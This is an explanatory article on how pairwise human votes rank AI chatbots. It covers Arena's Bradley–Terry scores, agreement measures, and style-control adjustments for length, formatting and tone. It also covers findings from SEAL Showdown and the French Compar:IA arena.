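# Shared preferences for length, formatting and confidence in crowd votes on AI answers

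## How people vote on AI answers and how their agreement is measured

Much of what developers know about the quality of AI chatbots comes from pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to rank chatbots and train new ones. In large collections of votes, longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win, and in some settings more confident ones do too. This may be because full, clear presentation is part of a good answer, or because raters (anyone who judges AI answers, volunteer or paid) share a bias. Or the average may hide quite different tastes. How much the apparent consensus reveals about shared values depends on which of these explanations is right, and that in turn depends on how people vote and what a measure of agreement can detect.

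### From one vote to a ranking

An arena is a public website where a user sees two anonymous AI answers to the same prompt and votes for one. The best-known collection of votes comes from Chatbot Arena, which researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened in April 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and now call it Arena.

A user of Arena types a question, such as how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. Arena's *How It Works* asks the user to decide which answer "best fits your needs" and gives no other guidance. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that they deliberately left out a scoring guide and asked only which answer was better, because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. In the interface they described, a user who could not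 choose could keep chatting until one model did better, or press "tie" or "both are bad". After the vote, the site reveals the names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), draws new models for the next response. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, a rule that dates from the launch post by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), *Chatbot Arena*.

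Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that exclude some blind votes. They thin out very common prompts (about 10% of votes), drop conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%), and remove users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. A user who consistently picks the longer answer would presumably pass all of these filters, since that pattern is not anomalous if most other users share it.

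To turn the remaining votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength score such that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. The idea is old: *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. For its first months the site used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjust after every game and so give recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from the group that then ran the site, announced the switch. Most AI models do not change between one vote and the next, and the operators have the whole history, so they can look for the one set of scores that makes all the recorded votes most probable. On the scale that Arena took over from chess, the formula is

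$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. Only the difference matters; adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction. A gap of 400 points corresponds to win odds of ten to one (win odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing), a convention that *ArtifactArena* (2026), a newer ranking of things that AI models build, also follows.

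On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a far cheaper model, had 1,436. This 91-point gap gives win odds of $10^{91/400} \approx 1.69$ to 1, or a predicted win rate of $1.69/2.69$, about 63%. The 7-point gap between first and second place gives a predicted win rate of 51%. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a 63% win rate can also come from 50 wins, 24 losses and 26 ties in 100 votes.

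That 63% could mean that everyone prefers Gemini's answer on 63% of prompts, or that 63% of users prefer it every time and the other 37% never do. Arena votes are poorly suited to distinguishing these cases, because normally only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the two answers. The exception was the video arenas, where several people could vote on the same pair until Arena restricted voting there to the person who wrote the prompt as well. Prompts also almost never recur across model pairs, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page on one set of arena votes. Nine million votes therefore contain almost no direct evidence of whether two people shown the same two answers would choose the same one.

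### Paid annotation and reward models

Researchers get that evidence mostly from paid annotation, in which a company hires people, often through a specialist vendor, to judge pairs of answers. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000. The data arrive in batches, and the buyer discards much of the early data while the two sides work out what they want. Annotators follow detailed written instructions that outsiders normally don't see. OpenAI's instructions for its 2022 model InstructGPT, one of the few public examples, contain pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

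The rating scale varies too. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one answer even when they thought the two were equally good. In such cases, length or layout could easily decide the choice. Other projects use a five-point scale that allows a tie. Some companies then process the results much as an arena does. Scale AI, according to its *Methodology*, has its own evaluators compare pairs of answers and fits the same Bradley–Terry model.

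An arena voter knows why the question was asked and can judge whether the answer helped. A paid annotator usually judges answers to someone else's question and follows rules set by others. Paid data is still especially useful for studying consensus, because the buyer can send the same pair of answers to three or four annotators and see whether they agree. However, Lambert lists as an open problem whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. If the instructions ask for thorough answers, two annotators may both choose the longer one regardless of their own preferences.

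Developers also use comparisons of this kind to fit reward models. A reward model is a model, usually itself a language model, that learns from human choices to score answers. Other models then train against its scores, or developers use them for evaluation. The mathematics is Bradley–Terry again, with one change: the score belongs to a single answer, not to the chatbot that wrote it. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the reward model produces scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

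$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will choose either one; a one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%. Training uses the recorded choices to adjust the model's parameters so that the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, with the largest adjustments when the model had scored the rejected answer much higher. The trained model can then score answers no human has seen. Each score combines everything that influenced the raters into one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the influences, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. If raters tended to choose longer answers, for good reasons or bad, the model predicts their choices better by scoring longer answers somewhat higher.

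### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

When two raters judge the same pairs, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which they choose the same answer. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs, with the two answers placed left and right at random:

| | Rater 2 picks left | Rater 2 picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 picks left** | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| **Rater 1 picks right** | 16 | 34 | 50 |
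| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 34 + 34 = 68 pairs, so raw agreement is 68%. That sounds better than it is, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their overall proportions of left and right but chose independently of the other. Each rater picks left half the time, so $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and kappa is $(0.68 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.36$. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. A value of 0.36 would normally be read as modest but real agreement about which answers are better.

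This agreement could come entirely from the answers' length. Two raters who ignored the content and each independently picked the longer answer 80% of the time would be expected to produce the same table. They would both pick the longer answer on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both pick the shorter one on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. Kappa corrects for the agreement that coin-tossing would produce, but not for agreement that comes from a shared bias, because a table of left and right votes can't distinguish that bias from a common judgement of quality.

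Kappa also depends on how the votes are labeled. Labeling the votes on the same 100 pairs as "picked the longer" or "picked the shorter" changes each rater's proportions to 80% and 20%. Expected agreement rises to 68%, equal to the observed figure, so kappa falls to zero. Most studies report agreement on which answer won, not on whether the longer one did, so their kappas can include agreement that comes from a shared preference for length.

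### Length, formatting and confidence

Length is the easiest of the three features to count. The usual unit is the token, a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one item. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang divided the difference between the two answers' token counts by the sum of the counts, so that the same difference counts for more between short answers. Twenty extra tokens come to 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. They also counted headers, bold passages and lists, which chatbots mark using a notation called Markdown. They used these measures for style control, which adjusts Arena scores for differences in length and formatting.

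These counts are exact, but they don't capture what the tokens and bullets are for. Three hundred extra tokens may be a worked explanation that lets the reader check the result, or the same advice stated three times. Li and colleagues gave the example of a reasoning problem, where a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better.

Confidence is harder to measure than length or formatting. It means how certain the wording sounds, not how likely the answer is to be right. A chatbot can state a wrong date without hedging, or add "I believe" or "probably" to a correct one. Researchers can count hedging words, but a word list misses much of the tone and can mistake the month "May" for a hedge. They can also ask human readers or another AI model to rate how sure an answer sounds, or write firm and hesitant versions of the same claim and see which one raters choose. These methods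 can disagree about the same answer, so findings about confidence depend partly on how it was measured.

### What makes a common preference a bias

A preference common to many raters is a shared bias if they would give it up after checking the content or thinking about what they wanted from the answer, and a value if they would keep it after doing both. The size of the majority does not show which it is. In May 2026 Arena reported that votes favoured the model on the left in a new kind of battle, which interrupts an ordinary chat to offer two answers. This is a bias, because people who thought about what they wanted would not choose an answer for its position on the screen, and Arena added a term to its Bradley–Terry model to account for it. In the same battles, Arena also found and corrected for an advantage for models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns.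 This preference is less clearly a bias, because someone halfway through a conversation might have a reason to want the next answer to fit with the last.

It is hard to tell whether a preference for length, formatting or confidence is a bias, but three signs help. First, the preference persists when the feature adds nothing to the content, as when raters choose a version of an answer that merely repeats itself. This sign can mislead with formatting, because a list may hold the same facts as a paragraph and still be quicker to use. Second, raters drop the preference after they check the facts or take time to reflect. Their second opinion is not always better, however, because a rater under questioning may switch to whatever sounds more respectable. Third, the preference works against what the rater wanted from the answer. For example, a user who needed one command picks a five-paragraph tutorial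 and then has to hunt for the command, or a user who needed the right dose picks an answer that sounded sure but was wrong. Researchers can apply this third test only if they know what the rater wanted, which a vote alone does not record.

Lambert cites two economists who wrote about the underlying problem long before chatbots. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that what people choose is not the same as what they prefer, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a rater can repeatedly pick the longer answer and still wish that length impressed them less.

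Collecting more votes reduces random error but does not remove a bias that voters share. With 10,000 independent votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is about half a percentage point. If a shared preference for longer answers adds five percentage points to one model's win rate, that bias remains even after ten million votes, though the estimate looks more certain. The range of possible ranks that Arena publishes beside each model has the same limitation because it is based on confidence intervals, which account for random error but not shared bias.

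Developers act on these votes. LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how laboratories train models and which models they release. If the preference for long, formatted answers is a bias, a laboratory that follows the votes will pad its answers with text its users would rather not read. A ranking that corrects for a genuine preference, however, leaves out something those users care about.

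## How much length and formatting move votes

In August 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place in Chatbot Arena's ranking with much larger models, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. Li and colleagues thought presentation partly explained both results, and they built style control to measure its effect.

### How style control works

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit uses only the names of the two models and the result of each vote. Style control adds a description of how the two answers differed. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses a Bradley–Terry model partly because such terms are easy to add.

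The description covers four features: length, headers, bold passages and list items. Each feature $f$ enters as a proportional difference:

$$d_f = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

The result ranges from −1 to 1. Six list items against two give 4/8, or 0.5. When neither answer has any headers, the formula is undefined. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ranked models in a small arena of its own using Arena's method, counts that case as no difference. When only one answer has headers, the published formula gives a difference of 1 whether that answer has one header or twelve.

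These differences vary more for some features than for others, so Li and colleagues put them on a common scale by standardizing them. After this step, a value of 1 means a gap of one standard deviation, which is a fairly typical gap for that feature. The four standardized differences, $z_1$ to $z_4$, then go into the formula beside the strengths of the two models:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

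$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, which Arena multiplies by $400/\ln 10$ to get its scores. Each $\gamma$ is a style coefficient, the estimated effect of one feature on the vote. A single fit finds the strengths and coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. If two answers match in length and formatting, every $z$ is zero, and so are the style terms. An adjusted score therefore predicts how a model would do against rivals whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

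One fit can separate a model's strength from its style because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If a model always wrote answers twice as long as everyone else's, there would be no way to tell from its record whether it won because of its strength or its length. But if GPT-4o-mini meets Claude 3.5 Sonnet a thousand times, its answer will be much longer in some battles and about the same length in others. The length coefficient comes from how much win rates rise when a model's length advantage is larger than usual for that pairing. The fit then uses that coefficient to adjust for the models' usual differences in length as well.

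### What the coefficients mean

The original version of LMSYS's post *Does style matter?* gives the estimates. The win rates in the third column follow from these estimates for two equally strong models whose answers differ only in the given feature, by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features in the fit | Win rate with a one-standard-deviation advantage | Coefficient, length left out of the fit |
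|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

If two models are equally strong, so that $\beta_A - \beta_B = 0$, and A's answer is one standard deviation longer with the same formatting, the exponent is 0.249 and A's win odds are $e^{0.249} \approx 1.28$ to 1. A's win rate is then 1.28/2.28, or about 56%, instead of 50%. An advantage of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by 1.65 and raises the win rate to 62%. How many extra words this takes depends on how much answer lengths vary in the pool of votes. If the standard deviation of the length difference were 0.33, for example, a one-standard-deviation advantage would mean an answer twice as long as its rival.

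Six extra wins in a hundred is a large effect on a leaderboard, though it is small for any single vote. On Arena's scale, a coefficient of 0.249 equals $400 \times 0.249/\ln 10$, or about 43 points, and in November 2026 only 7 points separated the first model from the second. If the coefficient measures how length itself affects votes, a laboratory that made its model's answers one standard deviation longer than its rivals', and changed nothing else, could expect to climb many places on an unadjusted ranking.

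Length has by far the largest coefficient, and Li and colleagues called the formatting effects "second order". The last column shows that the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 when length is left out of the fit, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list term picks up some of what the length term had explained. The coefficient for length changes much less when the formatting features are left out, rising from 0.249 to 0.267. So most of the apparent appeal of lists in these votes is associated with the length of the answers that contain them. The formatting coefficients are averages over all kinds of prompts, and a list may help in a set of instructions but hurt in a condolence letter, so the small coefficients do not show that voters were indifferent to formatting.

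### How the ranking changed

LMSYS also reported where models stood before and after each adjustment. The last column covers prompts that Arena classed as hard.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Both, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
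| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are statistically indistinguishable. Of the four models tied for sixth before the adjustment for length and formatting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell to eighteenth. Li and colleagues wrote that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth on the full set of prompts. Its clearest gain was on hard prompts, where it rose from fourth to third.

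A small coefficient can still have a large effect on a particular model's rank. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus two places, while controlling for formatting alone raised it eight, even though length had the much larger coefficient. The effect on a model depends on the coefficient multiplied by how much the model's style differs from its opponents'. Opus presumably used much less formatting than its rivals but didn't write much shorter answers.

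The adjustment demoted two small models and promoted larger ones that people already rated highly. This is weak evidence that the adjusted scores measure substance, because Li and colleagues set out to explain why the original ranking differed from those opinions. The top of the table moved little. ChatGPT-4o-latest came first with every adjustment, so length and formatting could not account for its lead.

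### Emojis and emotional tone

By 2025, new models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, so Arena extended the method to test whether this won more votes. The extension, called Sentiment Control, added a count of emojis and a label for tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, labeled the chatbot's side of each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena instructed it to judge only how the chatbot wrote, ignoring the user's messages and whether the subject was a happy one. "Very positive" meant enthusiastic and cheerful, which is different from sounding sure of the facts.

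When Arena added tone and emojis to its statistical model, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. When Arena removed the formatting features and kept only emojis and tone, a positive tone was still associated with more wins, and neutral and negative tones with fewer.

Arena also published win rates for each pair of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers, however, beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is likely because some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "roast me", and prefer a chatbot that goes along with the joke to one that holds back. Those users asked for a harsh tone, so it is hard to call their preference for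 it a bias.

The tone and length figures are not directly comparable, even though a 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 100 points, more than twice the estimate for one standard deviation of length. The length estimate comes from a fit that accounts for each model's strength, while the tone figures are win rates grouped by label. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, cheerful answers will win more often even among voters who ignore tone. Results for the "negative" label are also hard to interpret, because Arena's definition includes slightly dismissive answers, which may lose because they are unhelpful.

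The ranking changed again when Arena added tone, which suggests that the first adjustment had left some effects of style in the scores. A style-controlled score is adjusted only for the features included in the fit. Anything else voters like about a model's manner, such as its humor or its habit of praising the question, still affects the score along with the quality of its answers. Li and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison, is partly a matter of interpretation.

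### Voting in the middle of a conversation

Arena's voters come to a website to compare chatbots. The users in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) are chatting with a model of their choice in Scale AI's own application, which occasionally offers them a comparison. Those who accept see two answers to their latest message, one from the model they were using and one from another model, with the models' names hidden. They can prefer either answer, or mark both as good or both as bad. The conversation then continues from the winner.

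These users have verified accounts, one per person. About a third were in Asia and a quarter in North America, and their median age was 31. Nearly nine in ten had a college education, which Scale AI worked out from their résumés. Around 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons, and people with fewer than 20 accounted for 95% of all comparisons, so a few heavy users cannot have produced the results. Most prompts were everyday questions and chat, while coding accounted for 12.4% and reasoning for 4%.

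The preference for length appeared here too. The left answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the right one, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If left and right were otherwise interchangeable, the longer answer would win about 77% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (67 out of 87). But 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, a far bigger gap than most pairs of answers have. These win rates are also not adjusted for the possibility that the models that write the most are better models.

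Scale AI fitted a style-controlled Bradley–Terry model with three features. The first was the difference in token count between the two answers, without Arena's division by the sum. The second was the difference in their total number of Markdown elements. The third was loading time, since both answers appear on the screen as the models produce them and one may take longer. A further term accounted for any advantage of the model already in the conversation. Users favored answers that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load.

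Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average. The drop shows only that Gemini's wins were correlated with length. Scale AI took it as a sign of "a user bias for longer responses", but it would also happen if Gemini used the extra length to say more.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown when Scale AI called them through OpenAI's API, and Scale AI showed users the output unchanged. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. The missing formatting seems to have had more to do with how Scale AI accessed the models than with how well they answered, so it is less likely than most style differences to reflect a difference in quality. However, Scale AI did not test formatted and unformatted versions of the same o3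 answers, and with all three controls in place o3 was back in ninth.

The result for loading time is the strangest of the three, since few people would choose to wait. Scale AI suggested that users may take a delay as a sign that the model is thinking harder, and so expect a better answer. Its report leaves open a simpler possibility, that loading time is correlated with some other quality the fit did not measure. A model that works longer on a problem may give a better answer, and users may be rewarding the answer rather than the wait. Longer answers could likewise win votes because of some unmeasured quality rather than their length.

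### How Arena's leaderboard treats style now

Style control was optional at first, but it has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, who followed Arena's example in their own October 2026 study. The November 2026 scores for Gemini 4 Carbon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are therefore adjusted for style, and the 63% win rate they predict applies to answers of equal length and formatting. The rate could be higher or lower in real battles, where answers may differ in both.

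The size of the adjustment seems to have held steady for at least the first year. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. The models on the site had changed a great deal by then, so the coefficients probably do not reflect the quirks of a few chatbots from 2024. Their stability is weaker evidence of the cause, because the length coefficient would be equally stable if longer answers tended to be more complete in both years.

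Arena does not apply the adjustment everywhere. In August 2025, it returned its ranking of models that search the web to a standard Bradley–Terry fit, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. The leaderboard history that Arena later released has versions with and without style control for text, uploaded images, search and documents. The other six leaderboards, including web development and image generation, have only one version. The history has no separate leaderboard for Sentiment Control, although Arena had said it would add the feature to all categories. The operators published their ranking software, including the extension for style control, with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can try a different set of features.

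Arena's May 2026 corrections for position and company use the same mathematics as style control. But a site can randomly assign answers to the left or right, whereas an answer's length depends on the model that writes it. The factors that determine length may also affect the answer's quality.

### Why the votes cannot show that style caused them

In Li and colleagues' example of step-by-step reasoning, votes can favor longer answers even if no voter cares about length, because longer answers are more often right.

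A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that step-by-step answers to a set of problems are right 80% of the time and short answers 50% of the time. Raters ignore length, always choose a right answer over a wrong one, and choose at random when both are right or both are wrong.

| | Short answer right (50%) | Short answer wrong (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Long answer right (80%)** | 40%: coin toss | 40%: long answer wins |
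| **Long answer wrong (20%)** | 10%: short answer wins | 10%: coin toss |

The long answer wins 40% of comparisons outright and half of the 50% decided by a coin toss, so it wins 65% overall. Even though these voters have no preference for length, a regression on their votes would show a length effect considerably larger than the one Arena published for a one-standard-deviation advantage in length.

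Style control would then do harm. Suppose one model always works step by step and is right on 80% of problems, while another never does and is right on 50%. Raters prefer the first 65% of the time, which puts it about 108 points ahead. If the length coefficient comes from other models that sometimes show their steps and sometimes don't, the adjustment removes all 108 points and ranks the two models level. Real votes are nowhere near this extreme, but the adjustment can still remove part of a real difference in quality. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) point out in *What Wins a Vote?*, their analysis of the French arena Compar:IA, that a longer answer may be more complete, so controlling for length can remove useful information about quality.

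The strength term for each model captures how good the model is on average, so it does not control for differences in quality between its answers. A term for correctness would help, but arena users ask about their own code, holidays and essays, which usually have no answer key. Without such a term, the published coefficients could be too high or too low. A model may write more when it cannot answer a question well, and if its longest answers are often its worst, the regression will understate how much voters like length for its own sake.

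Li and colleagues called their analysis observational and said they hoped to run randomized trials. In such a trial, the researchers would choose which answer is longer instead of relying on the lengths the model happened to produce.

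## The view that presentation is part of a good answer

When Li and colleagues released style control, they wrote that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". LMArena later listed tone and formatting, along with helpfulness, among the components of preference it studies. A correct answer is of little use to someone who can't find it on the page. If presentation is part of a good answer, a voter who picks the better organized of two correct answers has judged well, and the winner's score should reflect that.

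The case is easiest to make for length. Someone who asks how to descale a coffee machine and is told "use vinegar" has a correct answer, but doesn't know how much to use, how long to leave it in or that the machine needs rinsing twice afterwards. An answer that includes all this has to be longer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), a study of AI models that act as judges, splits the quality a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as consistency and freedom from toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass tends to grow with length. It is measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the question. A new instruction adds a good deal of information mass, while repeating the same advice should add very little. As long as longer answers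 contain more information, a judge's preference for information looks the same as a preference for length. Because the study concerns AI judges, it offers a way to state the argument about human voters but no evidence for it.

### What headings and lists do for readers

There is better evidence for formatting, and most of it is older than chatbots. In a typical experiment, psychologists give two groups the same text, with headings for only one group, and then test what the readers remember. The test scores can show whether formatting helps readers, which votes cannot.

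The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018) reviews for German teachers. It covers 103 studies with 12,201 participants, and most of the comparisons involved university students. The studies tested signals such as headings, bold words, arrows and colored labels. On average, signals raised recall by 0.53 standard deviations and the ability to apply the material to new problems by 0.33. The gain in recall means that about 70% of learners with signals recalled more than the average learner without them. For headings and bold words in text, the gains were 0.71 for recall and 0.35 for applying the material, although the second figure comes from only nine comparisons.

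The benefit was close to zero in mathematics (0.08), and learners with signals spent more time on the material. Signals may save time when people check AI answers, however. *HoT* (2025) reports an experiment in which 63 students each checked ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Students worked faster when the answers highlighted the facts they relied on. The paper also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made readers less accurate.

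Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley (2012), in *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing*, reviewed the research on headings. Readers of a text with headings usually write better summaries and recall more when asked to write down everything they remember, but they do no better at recognizing specific facts. This seems to be because headings draw attention to the topics, so readers form a fuller outline of the text and later use it to retrieve the rest. Lorch and Lorch, in *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, found that headings improved recall of unfamiliar topics but not of familiar ones. This favors headings in chatbot answers, since people mostly ask about things they don't know. Seki, in *Using Lists to Improve Text Access*, found that readers remembered a list better when each item had its own line, and that this layout let them go back to selected points,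 as most people do with a recipe.

The same research also found that titles can distort what readers take from a text. When experimenters gave a text a title that stressed one of its two themes, readers remembered that theme better than the other. Office workers whose documents had incomplete titles failed to identify the topics that the titles left out. In one series of experiments, readers falsely remembered statements that fitted a text's title but were not in the text. Headings can therefore mislead readers, and a confident heading over a weak paragraph may do so in a chatbot's answer.

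It is also unclear how far these results apply to the amount of formatting chatbots now use. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, counted about 18 bold passages per answer in Arena battles from April to July 2025, up from about 6 in the summer of 2024. Bold type works by contrast with the text around it, so at some point a page must have too much of it to stand out. The reading experiments show that well-chosen signals can help readers, but not that voters choose formatted answers for that reason.

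### Who sets the standard

Adjusting a ranking replaces the voters' verdict with an estimate of what it would have been under other conditions, so anyone who does this owes the voters a reason. Arena's founders took this seriously at first. In Latent Space's podcast interview *In the Arena*, recorded while style control was still optional, they agreed that humans are biased but said it wasn't clear whether that was good or bad. They said that making the adjustment the default would introduce their own opinion, and asked, "why should our opinion be the one?" The host replied that having no opinion is also an opinion.

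The host had a point, because leaving the votes alone means deciding that everything that influenced voters should count, including which side of the screen an answer was on. Hardly anyone wants screen position to count, so people who see presentation as part of a good answer can't reject every correction, but they can ask for a separate reason for each one. A critic who wants to correct for headings or fuller explanations has to show that voters would disown those preferences as readily as a preference for one side of the screen, and a style coefficient does not show that. The argument is weaker for paid annotators, who may be following somebody's instructions.

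Economists routinely treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. Caoui's study applies this approach to Arena votes, treating each one as a consumer's choice between two products. It estimates how much an answer's formatting, readability and tone add to its appeal, and how much the model's benchmark scores add, allowing tastes to vary from prompt to prompt. Caoui then calculates what the models available in July 2024 and July 2025 were worth to users, given the mix of questions that people put to ChatGPT. The value rose by 38% if users picked the best model for every question and by 54% if they stayed with one company. Starting from a survey estimate of $98 a month, that is a gain of roughly $37 to $53 a month for each user.

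Greater intelligence, which Caoui measured by benchmark scores, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can handle, accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and better presentation accounted for the other 39%. Intelligence contributed 71% in coding, while presentation contributed 44% to 47% in practical guidance. Formatting added most to answers that gave information or practical guidance, where a reader is likely to be looking for a particular fact or step. This fits the idea that voters like formatting because they use it. But the calculation counts presentation as a benefit only because voters chose it. If layout misled them, some of that 39% was not a benefit, and the votes alone would not reveal this.

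### The French votes

The most detailed attempt to separate the elements of presentation comes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that users need no account and receive no payment, and that schools and universities use the site widely. Science and education together make up about a third of the topics. The operators describe their ranking as a record of preferences, not of performance on tasks.

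Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed 137,293 French-language votes in which one answer won outright, covering 116 models. In 11% of these cases the voter kept chatting after voting, so the researchers reconstructed the text each voter had seen at the moment of voting. They fitted the same kind of regression as Arena but with far more features, including emojis, code blocks, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

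The table gives the change in win odds for an advantage of one standard deviation in each feature. The last column comes from the 127,092 votes that had every measurement.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
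| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Between two equally strong models, one whose odds of winning are raised by 19.0% wins 54.3% of the time instead of 50%, and one whose odds are raised by 11.0% wins 52.6%. These percentages cannot be compared with Arena's coefficients, because the French study used the plain difference between two answers and Arena uses the proportional difference. Bold text has the largest effect of the formatting features in every column. Its estimate falls by more than half from the first column to the last because the features overlap, as they did in Arena's votes.

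Variety of vocabulary has the largest positive effect in the full model. The researchers measured it by taking every run of about 50 words, dividing the number of different words by the total, and averaging the results. This average hardly changes with the length of the answer, unlike the same ratio for a whole answer. People have to read an answer to notice its varied vocabulary, so the result suggests that voters do more than glance at the layout. It is less clear what they were rewarding. The measure may pick up technical terms or close attention to the topic, although the effect remained when the researchers excluded capitalized words (+13.3%) or common function words (+11.7%). The measure also doesn't detect advice that is repeated three paragraphs later.

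The results for length fit the argument about completeness quite well. An advantage of one standard deviation in length raised win odds by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. If voters want complete answers, extra text should matter most when an answer is short and has probably left something out. Variety of vocabulary showed the opposite pattern, raising win odds by 4.5% among short answers and 16.5% among long ones, perhaps because voters who already had enough text cared more about what was in it. Part of the contrast in length may arise because length was compared by plain token differences, which count 200 extra tokens the same in a short answer as in a long one. A voter who was merely impressed by bulk would also notice extra text more in a short answer.

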